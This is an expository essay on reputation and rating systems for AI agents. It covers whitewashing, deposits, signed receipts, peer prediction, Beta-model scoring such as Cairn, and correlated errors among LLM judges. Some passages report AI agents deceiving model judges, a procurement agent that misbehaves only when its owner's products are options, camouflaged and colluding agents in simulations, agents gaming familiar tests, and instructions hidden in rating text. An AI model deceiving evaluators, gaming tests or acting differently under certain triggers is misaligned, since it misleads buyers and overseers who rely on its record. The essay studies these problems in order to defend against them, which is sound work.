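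Testing helps detect changes that affect quality. Say the old version mistranslated 2% of clauses, and an independent tester gives each new version 50 secret clauses to translate. If the registry carries the record over to versions that make at most two errors, a version that is just as good as the old one will pass about 92% of the time, and one that mistranslates 10% of clauses will pass about 11% of the time. The test would probably miss the change in Sine's procurement agent, which behaves normally until its new owner's products are among the options.

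A sensible rule would treat good and bad records differently after a large change to an agent. Buyers should discount praise for the old configuration, because it may no longer predict how the agent will behave. Complaints should stay visible under the operator's name, with a note of what has changed since, so that the operator can't escape them by releasing a new version.

### The price of a fresh start

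An operator can also escape complaints against it by abandoning the name and returning under another, which is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is still possible if new names are free.

In each round of their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and everyone can look up what each name has done. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1, and two players who cheat each other get 0. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them. If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everybody except those who had broken this rule in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return in the next round under a new name and look like a newcomer.

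Newcomers therefore have to cooperate with established players, even though those players sometimes cheat them. The cheating must be frequent enough that no player gains by cheating an honest partner and then starting again under a new name. Suppose that a tenth of the players leave after each round. A player who cheats an honest partner gains 1 and has a 0.9 chance of still being in the game for the next round. Under its new name, it then has a 0.9 chance of meeting an established player, and loses 2 if that player cheats it. Otherwise it meets another newcomer, whom it could have cheated for a gain of 1 under its old name. If established players always cheated newcomers, the expected loss would be 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or 1.71. Starting again therefore stops being worthwhile once they cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds, since 0.58 × 1.71 is roughly 1.

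The average payoff per round is then

1 − *α* / (2 − *α*),

where *α* is the share of players who leave after each round. If a tenth leave, the average falls from 1 to about 0.95. If a quarter leave, it falls to 0.86, because a larger share of the population is always new.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. If nobody made mistakes, players could prevent all cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for good after a single act of it. But in a large population somebody will make a mistake in almost every round, which would trigger the threat and end all cooperation. In the equilibrium they analyze, most cooperation survives, but the losses fall on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

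New AI agents would probably pay these dues by accepting lower prices. Suppose an agent can gain $40 by cheating, a new name costs $5, and newcomers earn $3 less than established agents on each of their first ten jobs. If a dollar later is worth as much as a dollar now, a fresh start costs $35 ($5 for the name and $30 in lost earnings), so whitewashing leaves the operator $5 ahead. Raising the price of a name to $15 makes whitewashing unprofitable, because a fresh start then costs $45, but every honest newcomer has to pay that $45 too.

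The fee needed to deter cheating rises quickly as cheating becomes harder to detect. If buyers of $500 translations discover only one skipped second pass in four, the operator gains an average of $560 from skipping them before its record suffers. Since the operator would also lose the same $30 in earnings, the fee for a name would have to exceed $530. Few small operators would pay that to win a first job worth $500.

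A fee also burdens poor players more than rich ones. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. The fee has to exceed 100 to outweigh the 1 that a rich player gains by cheating, but a poor player expects only about 10 from the entire game and would stay out.

### Deposits and verified operators

With a refundable deposit, honest newcomers get most of their money back. In the $40 example, an operator might pay $5 for the name and deposit another $40, which it recovers if it retires the name with a clean record. A cheat would lose the full $45, even if buyers paid newcomers the full price from the first job, while an honest newcomer would lose $5 and the use of the $40 until it was refunded. Unlike a deposit, a plain fee needs no central authority to judge conduct, which Friedman and Resnick count as an advantage.

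A registry could also link each agent to a verified operator, so that complaints about one agent would count against the operator's next one. Under ANS, for instance, a rating service could combine the records of all agents that share a legal entity identifier. Hu and colleagues point out that agents are easy to discard, but an operator would gain little by discarding one if the record stayed with the company. To escape its record, a dishonest operator would have to set up a new company or borrow someone else's identity, which usually takes more money and effort than making a new key.

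The drawback is less privacy. An agent's record might reveal which clients its operator works for, or connect a person's medical questions with their purchases. Chan and colleagues warn that times and details in incident reports could identify users even if the ID contains no name. Governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID, and services might unfairly turn away people who resemble past offenders.

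Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise where an intermediary issues each person one pseudonym for each field of activity. The operator creates a new key, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the intermediary with a request signed in its real name. The intermediary checks that the operator has not asked before and signs the disguised key. The operator then removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. Buyers can see that this is the operator's only pseudonym in the field, but even the intermediary can't tell whose it is if the operator waits a while before using it.

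The intermediary still has to decide how broad a field should be. If legal translation is a field of its own, an operator caught cheating there can start over in medical translation. If one pseudonym covers everything an operator's agents do, anyone who identifies the operator behind one job can link that operator to all the other jobs.

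## Recording an interaction and getting an honest evaluation

With an identifier, buyers know whose record they are reading, but somebody could still have invented the entries. In its evaluation of the $500 job, for example, the purchasing agent wrote that the translation arrived on time but the lawyer found two of ten clauses wrong. A stranger who reads this can't tell whether the job took place, whether the lawyer exists, or whether the company sells translations itself.

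### What goes into the record

| Element | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by both sides | The holders of both keys agree that this exchange took place | Whether the two are independent of each other |
| Proof of payment | $500 moved from one account to another | Whether one person owns both accounts, or the seller quietly returned the money |
| The translation, or its hash | A file shown later is the one that the agent delivered | Whether the translation is accurate |
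| Rating, with scale and task type ("2 of 10 clauses wrong; Korean to English, legal") | What the rater claims, and about what kind of work | Whether the claim is true |
| Stated reason ("clause 7 reverses who pays for defects") | Nothing by itself, but it gives others something specific to check | Whether the rater left anything out |

A signed receipt is weak evidence if the party it is meant to check holds the signing key. Most commercial tools for monitoring agents collect their data from inside the agent's own software. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that a faulty or hijacked agent therefore also writes the account of what it did. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent signs a receipt for every tool call. The language model can't reach the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened, but a dishonest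 operator could. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent signs first and a policy-enforcement service countersigns, but that service is not the other party to the deal.

Figuera's own protocol, Sello, gives the key to the service that receives an agent's call. The service signs a record of the exchange, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and enters it in a transparency log. This checks the agent that makes the call, which in the translation job is the purchasing agent. But the company wants evidence about the translation agent, so it needs the purchasing agent to sign the order and the translation agent to sign the delivery. Signet, one of seven other formats that Figuera compares with Sello, already supports signing by both sides.

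The translation agent should sign both when it accepts the order and at the end. If it could wait for the lawyer's verdict before signing anything, it could refuse to sign after a bad job, leaving no receipt. The time of signing also needs to come from an outside source, since a signer can enter a false time. Sello uses the log's clock to decide whether a receipt was made before a key was stolen, and the same clock could help settle whether a delivery met a 24-hour deadline.

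Valid receipts don't show whether others are missing. A log can prove that ten entries are genuine while its operator withholds ten others, and a job that two parties arrange privately leaves no entry. Two parties can also collude to sign receipts for jobs that never happened. Requiring proof of payment makes this more expensive, but if they can return the money to each other, each fake job costs them only the transaction fees.

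The company won't want to publish its supply agreement, so the record would contain hashes of the Korean original and the English translation. In a dispute, the company shows both files to an arbitrator, who recomputes the hashes. Sello's receipts work this way. Each takes up less than half a kilobyte, and a laptop creates one in about half a millisecond. Even so, Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, because services have no reason to issue receipts. Sellers who want to build a reputation might have a reason, but they would need customers to disclose some receipts, since strangers can't read the encrypted ones.

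Raters may also skip the evidence if the format lets them, and ERC-8004 makes most of it optional.

### Checking the work

The lawyer's review is one of six ways to check an agent's work. Three of them test whether the agent ran the program it promised to run, and the other three test whether the result is any good. For an agent built on a language model, a reasonable ranking is:

| Question | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
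|---|---|---|---|
| Did the promised program produce this output? | Cryptographic proof | Attestation by secure hardware | Re-execution |
| Is the output any good? | Expert review | Automated tests | Language model as judge |

A cryptographic proof lets anyone confirm mathematically that a particular program turned a particular input into this output. It can do this without revealing the input, but it takes extra computing. Secure hardware usually needs less computing, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. In re-execution, a checker runs the same program on the same document and compares the results. This works very well for a calculation with one right answer, but a language model may word a clause differently each time, so a mismatch proves little. The checker also has to see the confidential document.

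All three methods would pass a translator that ran exactly as promised but translated badly. They also usually can't confirm claims about the outside world, such as a supplier's emissions. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, a British research centre announced in November 2026, hopes to change that by tying data to its physical source. Its *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* presents this as a hypothesis and gives no results so far.

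Expert review comes closest to what the company wants to know, but its accuracy depends on how much the expert reads. If 5 of the agreement's 100 clauses are wrong, an expert who reads ten at random has only about a 42% chance of seeing a wrong one. Experts also disagree, and some could approve bad work in return for a favour. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore suggests assigning reviewers at random.

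Automated tests can detect a missing clause or an altered figure, but probably not a sentence that reverses who pays for defects. Agents may also learn to pass familiar tests without being able to do the work, so some tests should be new each time.

A language model can read the whole agreement cheaply and may notice errors of meaning that no automated test covers. If the translation agent were merely careless, a model would probably be a better judge than the tests. The model judge ranks last because an agent can deliberately try to fool it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The largest judge had only 7 billion parameters, and today's best models may well do better. But a registry that used a small judge to save money could create the same gap in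 size between judge and agent.

### AgentReputation

Chishti and colleagues propose a system that records the strength of each check along with its outcome, which distinguishes work that passed an automated scan from work that passed a week of expert review. Every check produces an entry with seven fields: the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the method, the time, and an integrity field for later disputes, reversals and penalties. Strength is a rank, and in their example automated tests rank above static analysis, which inspects code without running it, and below review by experts who try to break the work.

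The system also keeps a separate record, called a reputation card, for each type of task. Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with a job to audit a financial program that handles $10 million:

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 500 jobs, 92% successful, automated tests | 50 jobs, 88% successful |
| Security audits | 10 jobs, automated scanners | 30 jobs, 85% successful, expert review |

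A single overall score would favour α, but AgentReputation ignores the debugging jobs and favours β, because β has more audits and they went through a stronger check. The system could reject α or require a larger deposit from it. A policy engine, which turns cards into decisions, would also use them to set how much data and how many tools an agent may use.

AgentReputation is an untested design. Chishti and colleagues invented both agents and report no experiment. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure the strength of a check. This is a serious gap because each card is supposed to weight its entries by strength, and a ranking can't show how many passed scans should count as much as one expert review. The ranking may also hide differences within a method, such as whether a lawyer read ten clauses or all 100.

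Separate cards leave less evidence on each one. An 85% success rate over thirty audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 94%. If the registry split security audits further, for instance by programming language, most cards would hold too few jobs to be useful. But if a single card covered all translation, an agent's success with product leaflets would count as evidence that it can translate indemnity clauses.

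### Paying for reports

All this evidence depends on raters reporting, and doing so honestly. Rating takes time and mostly benefits others, and a rater may fear a bad rating in return. *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management* (Jurca and Faltings, 2003) adds that competing agents have reasons to lie, because praising a rival slightly lowers their own relative standing and making a false complaint raises it.

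Their remedy is a side payment, which is separate from the deal. Broker agents sell reputation information and buy reports. After each deal, a trader reports 1 if its partner cooperated and 0 if it cheated. The broker pays only if the report matches the next one that another trader files about the same partner. Brokers break even by setting the price of information equal to the average payment for a report. Honest traders then roughly recover what they spend on information, while liars gradually lose money.

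Jurca and Faltings reason that a partner who cooperates with probability *p* behaves the same way twice in a row with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. For *p* = 0.9 it is 0.82, but this is an average over cooperation and cheating. A trader who has just seen this partner cheat, which is rare, should still expect the next report to be a 1 with probability 0.9, so a false report would be paid nine times as often as an honest one. The scheme avoids this only by assuming that the partner will behave next time as it did last time.

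It also assumes that most other traders are honest. In a simulation with 10,000 traders, the liars ended up poorer when they made up 1% of the population. As their share grows, the record becomes less accurate. If a fifth of traders always report the opposite of what they saw, a partner who cooperates 90% of the time appears to cooperate only 74% of the time. If half do, every partner's score approaches 0.5 and the record is useless.

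### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) solves the problem that rare events cause when raters are rewarded for agreeing. In its method, called peer prediction, raters report only what they saw. The registry converts each report into a forecast of what another rater will report, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy.

For example, say that an agent's service is good with probability 0.7. A rater sees "good" with probability 0.9 if the service is good and 0.2 if it is bad. For a rater who has seen "bad", the calculation goes like this:

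1. The overall chance of seeing "bad" is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.
2. The chance that the service is good after all is 0.07 / 0.31 = 0.226.
3. The chance that another honest rater will report "good" is 0.226 × 0.9 + 0.774 × 0.2 = 0.358.

If the rater honestly reports "bad", the registry forecasts a "good" from the next rater with probability 0.358, which is exactly what the rater believes. A false "good" would lead to a forecast of 0.839. The expected squared errors are as follows, and a lower error earns more:

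| | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw "good" | 0.135 | 0.366 |
| Saw "bad" | 0.461 | 0.230 |

Honesty is best in both rows, as long as the other rater is honest. Lying after a bad experience lowers the rater's expected score by (0.839 − 0.358)², or 0.231, just as exaggerating lowered the expected score of the agent that declared a 95% on-time rate.

Now suppose the agent has an excellent record, with a 0.95 chance of good service. A rater who sees "bad" still expects the next rater to report "good" with probability 0.69, so a rater paid only for agreement would do better to lie and report "good". Under peer prediction, the honest report still has the lower expected error, 0.213 compared with 0.253 for the lie.

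The registry can multiply the payments to cover the cost of a proper check. With the original numbers, a rater who looks at the work and reports honestly has an average error of 0.164, while one who reports "good" without looking has an average error of 0.236. If looking costs $20, the registry must pay at least $279 per unit of accuracy, and the payment for a single honest rating could vary by almost $190 depending on what the other rater reports. To outweigh a $100 bribe for a false "good", the rate must exceed about $430. Miller and colleagues show that the registry can add or subtract a fixed amount without changing these incentives, so the average payment can be modest, but some honest raters would then lose money through bad luck.

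The registry also has to know the three probabilities or estimate them from past ratings, and raters have to agree with its estimates. Two raters must also have experienced the same thing, so the method suits films and restaurants better than a confidential agreement with one buyer. The registry could compare the company's report with the next client's, but as Miller and colleagues note, a seller who varies its quality can leave the ratings unrelated. An operator who replaces the agent's model between the two jobs would do the same.

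*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which covers AI-assisted research in economic theory, describes a scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed for a related reason. The scheme scored each grader against a number unrelated to what that grader had seen, so it couldn't reward honesty.

### When everyone says "good"

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. Everyone reporting "good" every time without looking is also an equilibrium. In the example, each rater's forecast is then 0.839 and the other report is always "good", so the squared error is 0.026. A lone rater who reports "bad" has an error of 0.412. If everyone always reported "bad", the error would be 0.128, still lower than the average of 0.164 under honest reporting. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) cites a general result that, for ratings with two possible values, at least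 one dishonest equilibrium always pays more than honest reporting if each report is compared with only one other.

Miller and colleagues suggest funding each rater's payment from the others, so that raters can't all gain at once. Raters then can't profit by all lying, but they still save themselves work if they say "good" without looking.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a later method, by Dasgupta and Ghosh, that uses several jobs. The method rewards two raters for agreeing about the same job and penalises them for agreeing about different jobs. Honest raters in the example agree about the same job with probability 0.778 and about two unrelated jobs with probability 0.572, so each earns 0.206 on average. If both always say "good", they always agree in both cases and earn 1 − 1 = 0.

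This simple version works for two possible ratings but can fail with a scale of one to five, where a 4 from one rater makes a 5 from another more likely. Shnayder and colleagues found this pattern in grades on a large online course platform. Their mechanism also rewards pairs of different ratings that tend to occur together. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the mechanism's designer has to know those pairs in advance. With many jobs, a registry could estimate them from the ratings. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) offers another mechanism that pays honest raters more than raters whose reports are unrelated to what they saw.

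In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), each rater gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. If raters expect 20% of reports to be "bad" and 31% are, "bad" scores well even though most raters said "good".

Raters can defeat even these methods by using the same shortcut instead of judging quality. For example, two raters might both say "good" whenever a translation is long, because checking its length is quicker than reading it. Their reports would vary from job to job but match on each job, so the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule would pay them.

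### Tests with people and language models

The theory has worked rather badly with people. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had online workers play a game in which each player privately received one of two kinds of sweet and reported which it was. In groups of three, a round paid an average of $0.91 if everyone reported honestly and $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's. The players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier reports. The share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% over 20 rounds. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

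Another version, with four players, paid $0.50 on average for honesty and only $0.15 for unanimity. That stopped nearly all the unanimous claims, but not one of the 103 games ended with everyone honest. When players simply received $0.90 a round whatever they said, two thirds were honest throughout. But those players saw nobody else's reports, and being honest took no effort, whereas checking a translation carefully does. Even so, a clever payment rule can evidently make raters think about the rule instead of the work. Gao and colleagues do cite some evidence on the other side, from a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used Prelec's method.

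The work with language models is less directly related to this problem, because the models in Qiu and colleagues' experiments answer questions rather than rate other agents. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the improvement in that estimate. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it again to prefer high-scoring answers. The second round of training restored most of the model's lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters.

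The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so success in one field is weak evidence of success in legal translation. Collusion was also a problem. In groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when they were a minority, but better when they made up at least half the group. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Raters that run on the same model may make the same mistakes even without colluding.

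A registry could instead pay raters a flat fee and have an expert recheck a random sample of ratings. Shnayder and colleagues cite this remedy from other researchers. If a lawyer rechecks one rating in 20 and always recognises a false one, the penalty for a lie worth $10 to the rater has to exceed $200. The registry would have to collect that sum as a deposit or be able to find the rater afterwards.

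## Combining evaluations into a score

A score lets a purchasing agent compare translation agents without reading all 400 evaluations of each one. Reading them would be slow, and a malicious rater could hide instructions in the text. The score's usefulness depends on the rule that combines the ratings, because some rules let a single rater decide the result.

### Means and medians

The simplest rule is to take the mean. Suppose nine buyers each rate a translation agent 90 out of 100. If the registry accepts any number, a competitor can bring the mean down to 0 with a rating of −810. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the share of false entries needed to move a result arbitrarily far. For the mean it is practically zero, since one false entry is enough no matter how many honest ones there are. ERC-8004's built-in summary is a plain mean, and *Can Trustless Agents Be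 Trusted?* (2026) calculates that a single rating of about −155,000 would take the registry's most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings, from a mean of 99.9 to 0.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents that attack, but the competitor can still submit several bad ratings. Two zeros would lower the mean in the example from 90 to 74.

The median, the middle rating when all are in order, has a breakdown point of one half. The competitor could add eight zeros to the nine honest ratings without moving the median from 90. The median also removes a reason to exaggerate. A buyer who thinks the agent deserves 70 can pull the mean closer to 70 by reporting 0, but 70 and 0 have the same effect on the median because both are below the middle. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the general result that nobody can move a median towards their own opinion by misreporting it.

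The median is a poor summary of many agents' records. An agent that does seven jobs in ten perfectly and fails the other three might get seven ratings of 100 and three of 0. Its median is 100, the same as for an agent that never fails. A trimmed mean, which discards perhaps the highest and lowest tenth of ratings before averaging, is a compromise between the mean and the median. But it would also discard the rating for a genuine disaster that happened once in 20 jobs.

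None of these rules accounts for how much evidence there is, so a new agent with a single perfect rating would outrank one that had done 388 of 400 jobs well.

### The Beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, deal with this by estimating the probability *p* that an agent's next job will be good. Before there are any ratings, the model treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For any given *p*, the chance of seeing a particular sequence of *r* good jobs and *s* bad ones is *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*. The model gives each value of *p* a weight in proportion to that chance. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters *α* = *r* + 1 and *β* = *s* + 1, and its mean is

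*α* / (*α* + *β*) = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with no ratings gets a score of 0.5, one with a single success gets 0.67, and one with 388 successes in 400 jobs gets 0.97. Jøsang and Ismail also let a rater split a rating between good and bad, and they give more weight to valuable jobs, so a $500 contract can outweigh a $5 leaflet.

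ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the basic model assumes that *p* never changes. That is a bad assumption for an agent whose operator can replace its model at any time. Jøsang and Ismail allow for change with a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old ratings each time a new one arrives.

### How Cairn calculates a score

Cairn applies the Beta model to AI agents. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe it as a shared memory. Agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and rate it afterwards. Each rating has a score *s* from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and a weight *w*, which is normally 1 but 0.5 if the rater only inspected the thing without using it. The calculation has five steps:

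1. Fade the old evidence. After *t* days, *α* becomes 1 + (*α* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/3), and *β* changes in the same way. Old evidence therefore loses half its weight every three days.
2. Add the new rating: *ws* to *α*, and *w*(1 − *s*) to *β*.
3. Calculate the mean, *α* / (*α* + *β*).
4. Calculate the confidence, *c* = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* = *α* + *β* − 2 is the amount of evidence left and *k* is 3.
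5. Combine them into a score: *c* × mean + (1 − *c*) × 0.5.

The last step is called shrinkage, because it pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. Three cases show the effect:

| Case | *α*, *β* | Mean | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent gets one worst possible rating | 1, 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| A new agent gets ten perfect ratings at once | 11, 1 | 0.917 | 0.769 | 0.821 |
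| The same agent after three idle days | 6, 1 | 0.857 | 0.625 | 0.723 |

Shrinkage keeps one hostile rater from doing much damage to a newcomer. But it only limits the effect of each individual rating, so ten perfect ratings from the operator's friends also produce a score of 0.821.

Cairn reports the confidence alongside the score because the score alone is ambiguous. An agent that nobody has rated and an agent with 50 fresh successes and 50 fresh failures both score 0.5, but the first has a confidence of 0 and the second has a confidence of 0.97. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that a reputation needs at least two numbers. It also recommends keeping the history of the score, since an agent may build a good reputation, exploit it and then rebuild it.

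When a buyer asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out anything with a confidence below 0.3. Two fresh ratings are enough to pass that threshold. An agent with ten perfect ratings would fall below it after about nine idle days.

### The cost of forgetting quickly

A half-life of three days makes sense for a web service that can break and recover within a few days. It would suit the translation agent badly because the score would partly measure how busy an agent is. If the translation agent did one flawless job every day, its score would never exceed 0.72, because old ratings would lose weight as fast as new ones added it. An agent that did ten good jobs in a single day would briefly outrank it.

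Bad scores fade too. Ten worst possible ratings at once give a score of 0.179, but after two idle weeks it is back to 0.49, with a confidence of only 0.12. An operator could therefore escape a bad score by waiting, without paying for a new name. Cairn keeps the old ratings in its log, so a careful buyer could still find them. However, a lawyer may discover a mistranslated clause months after delivery, and by then the score would reflect almost nothing from when the agent did the work.

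*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, shrinks *α* and *β* by the same factor, so an idle agent keeps its mean and only the certainty falls. Under this rule, the agent with ten perfect ratings would keep its mean of 0.917, and a bad agent would keep its low one. But a highly rated agent whose operator has since made it worse would also keep its high mean until new ratings came in. A registry could use different half-lives for different kinds of work, or let good ratings fade faster than bad ones.

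### Simulations with dishonest agents

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule in simulations with six kinds of agent:

| Behaviour | Answers given to other agents | Ratings given to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
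| Colluder | Correct only for its own group | 1 inside the group, 0 outside |
| Camouflaged | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

In each interaction, an agent chose a partner, received a right or wrong answer and submitted a rating. The researchers set *k* to 5, which gives a more conservative score than 3, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

When raters were truthful, the rule's final scores for faulty agents differed from their true success rates by an average of only 0.017. The rule also caught 95% of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period, and the rest in longer runs. If buyers favoured agents with high scores, a camouflaged agent lost most of its work once its score fell. Its bad ratings then faded, other agents tried it again, and the rule caught it again, but each time this happened someone received a wrong answer.

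Slander did little harm as long as slanderers were a clear minority. As they approached half of the population, the system went from wrongly flagging almost no honest agents to flagging nearly all of them. Groups of colluders also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

This sudden failure follows from the averaging. If 30% of an honest agent's ratings are false zeros, its mean is about 0.7. At 45% the mean is 0.55, and at 55% it is 0.45, so a small increase in false ratings can move the agent below a cut-off of 0.5. Shrinkage can't prevent this because it pulls scores towards 0.5 from either side without moving them across.

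### Why low-rated agents still need testing

How buyers used the scores also affected how well the system could identify liars. Chard and colleagues measured this by F1, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and has a maximum of 1.

| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
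| Only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

Refusing to use low-rated agents prevents new evidence about them from being collected. With *k* at 5, a single worst rating leaves a new agent with a score of 0.472 and a confidence of 0.17. If everyone then refuses to use it, nobody can add a second rating, and the first one counts for less over time. The ratings therefore can't distinguish a dishonest agent from an honest one that had one bad day.

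An F1 of 0.07 doesn't mean that buyers were cheated more often, because a liar that nobody uses can't give wrong answers. The harm falls mainly on honest agents with an unlucky start. Applied as written, the filter would also exclude every newcomer, because a newcomer's confidence is zero.

Psychologists and economists know a milder version of this problem as the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which someone tries an option twice. The option's payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above 0, the person tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Across both outcomes, the person's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and a 58.7% chance of being below 0.

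The bias arises because people try an option less often after an unlucky start, so a low estimate mostly goes uncorrected, while further tries correct a high one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more tries bring the expected average down to 0.17. If they average −1, one more try only brings it up to −0.67. Denrell proves that the bias remains whenever people try poorly rated options less often, even if they never abandon them, although it disappears as the number of tries grows. So some honest translation agents will have scores that are too low even if every rater is truthful and every buyer is reasonable.

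The remedy is to give some work to agents with weak or poor records. *FlyRoute* (2026), a system for assigning tasks to agents, sends some tasks to agents it has little data on, when the tasks seem to fit their abilities. The company wouldn't want its supply agreement assigned this way, but a registry could pay low-rated agents to translate documents it already has good translations of, so that no client would bear the risk. Cairn's fading scores also lead buyers to try bad agents again, but at the buyers' own expense.

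Negative records can also be hard to find. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and search for tools that others have used for it. Chard and colleagues ran 894 such searches over the records of 218 tools and data sources. The tool or source that an agent had actually used appeared in the top five results in 65% of searches. The rate was 34% for those with mostly negative records and 72% for the rest, because reports of failure tend to resemble the task description less closely than reports of success do. A buyer who searches for "Korean legal translation" and sees no warning about an agent should therefore look up that agent by name before hiring it.

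### Raters that make the same mistakes

The Beta model adds up ratings as if each were a separate piece of evidence, an assumption Jøsang and Ismail state. That assumption is doubtful when the raters are AI models. Chard and colleagues had one of Google's Gemma models rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Claude Sonnet then rated 3,306 of the comments again, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.85. This suggests that the ratings don't depend much on which model gives them, but it doesn't show that they are right, because both models could be making the same mistakes.

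Statisticians can estimate how much independent information a group of raters provides. If *n* raters' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number of raters is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*).

With a correlation of 0.3 between raters, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and 100 are equivalent to about 3.3. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent raters can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

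Suppose 100 such raters each give an agent a perfect rating on the same day. Cairn's formula would give it a score of 0.98 with a confidence of 0.97. If the formula counted the 100 ratings as 3.3, the score would be 0.66 and the confidence 0.52.

A correlation of 0.3 between judges' errors is realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges with the same accuracy. The panel got 72.0% right, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

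Choosing one model from each developer didn't help, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four datasets. By a rough estimate, ten human judges were equivalent to between four and six independent ones on the same kind of question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tended to make the same errors.

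Kohli's judges all answered the same questions, while raters in a registry usually see different jobs, so the raters' errors may be less correlated unless the agent keeps making a kind of mistake they can't recognise. That is most likely when the agent and its raters run on similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given it too. If the translation agent misreads an indemnity clause, a rater built on the same model may well misread it the same way and approve the translation.

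A registry could record which model each rater runs on and limit the combined weight in a score of raters that use the same model. Models from different developers also share errors, so the registry would still need some ratings from people, or from tests with known answers, to measure how inaccurate the model raters are.

### What a single number hides

Even a perfectly accurate success rate leaves out a lot, such as which tasks an agent does reliably. One agent might always translate contracts correctly and always fail on patents, while another gets each document right half the time, at random. If half of their work is contracts and half is patents, both have a success rate of 50%, but a buyer can safely give contracts to the first agent and can't rely on the second for either.

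Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The agent that is good only at contracts would score 1, and the random one would score 0. Consistency is one of their four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness to changed conditions, an agent's ability to predict its own failures, and safety. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

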